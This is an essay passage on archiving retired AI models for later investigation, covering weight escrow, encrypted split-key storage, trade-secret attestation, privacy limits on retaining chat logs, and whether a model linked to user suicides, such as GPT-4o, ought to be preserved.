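A company that keeps its own archive controls evidence that could be used against it. With escrow, an independent custodian would hold a copy and hand it over only under agreed conditions. Software customers have long used escrow to obtain a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI developer could deposit each version before releasing it, and the custodian could give investigators access after a court order or a serious incident.

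The copy would then survive bankruptcy, and the company couldn't quietly delete it. But a deposit of weights alone would have the same gaps as Anthropic's promise, and the custodian would need suitable chips to run the model. Companies that change their systems every few days would have to automate the deposits. They could save space by sending the prompts, settings and code each time, which are much smaller than the weights, and depositing the weights only when the weights change.

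Others want the public to have access. After OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, the #keep4o user campaign demanded that the company publish the model's text-only weights. *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (2024), in *Nature Communications*, is more cautious. It calls on developers and policymakers to devise ways of retiring commercial models, balancing developers' reasonable interest in restricting access against the value of preserving technological history and letting scientists compare versions.

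Historians and scientists may not need the exact system a particular user encountered, so an archive designed for them might omit the old filters and serving code. Such an archive would still help investigators more than no archive. Outsiders can test a model with published weights without asking the developer, as Gao and colleagues did when they compared hosted Llama models with Meta's originals.

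Unless the company publishes the model's weights, every extra copy gives thieves another target, and stolen weights can't be recalled. The company and custodian could reduce the risk by encrypting the archive and splitting the key, so that neither could open it alone. Investigators could also work at a secure site without taking the weights away, as Ezell and colleagues suggest.

Weights, change logs and system prompts may be trade secrets, since all of them could help a competitor. Showing them only to investigators protects the provider but makes it harder for the public to judge the investigation. Attestation is easier to combine with secrecy, because the provider can publish hashes of the files without publishing the files. It has to show an investigator the files only if the investigator needs to check them.

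Logs raise a much bigger privacy problem than weights. OpenAI fought the preservation order in The New York Times' copyright case partly by arguing that it ignored users' choices about privacy (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025). The court was not persuaded, and in January 2026 it also upheld an order to hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed, finding that the safeguards met the privacy objections, according to Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*.

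Duane Morris advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, and to propose limits on the period covered. After an incident, a company could keep the affected conversations and a sample of similar ones while continuing to delete the rest. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period for everyone, with longer storage in riskier settings, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it requires companies to keep some private conversations in which nothing went wrong.

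Archived weights can also raise privacy problems, because models sometimes memorise personal information from their training data. European guidance on secure AI systems, *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, warns against improperly retaining personal data when a system is retired. An archive would need a legal basis for keeping such data and strict limits on who could query the model.

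**Keeping a harmful model.** Some people may feel that a model linked to suicides should not exist. They have some reason to worry that a company will bring it back, since OpenAI restored GPT-4o once after users asked for it. Publishing the weights would be worse, because anyone could then run the model without OpenAI's filters and OpenAI could never withdraw it.

An encrypted archive avoids most of this danger because nobody can use the model without permission. OpenAI took a similar approach with the main research model in the Hugging Face attack. Such an archive could let the families suing over GPT-4o have their experts test the versions their relatives used, without making the model available to other users.
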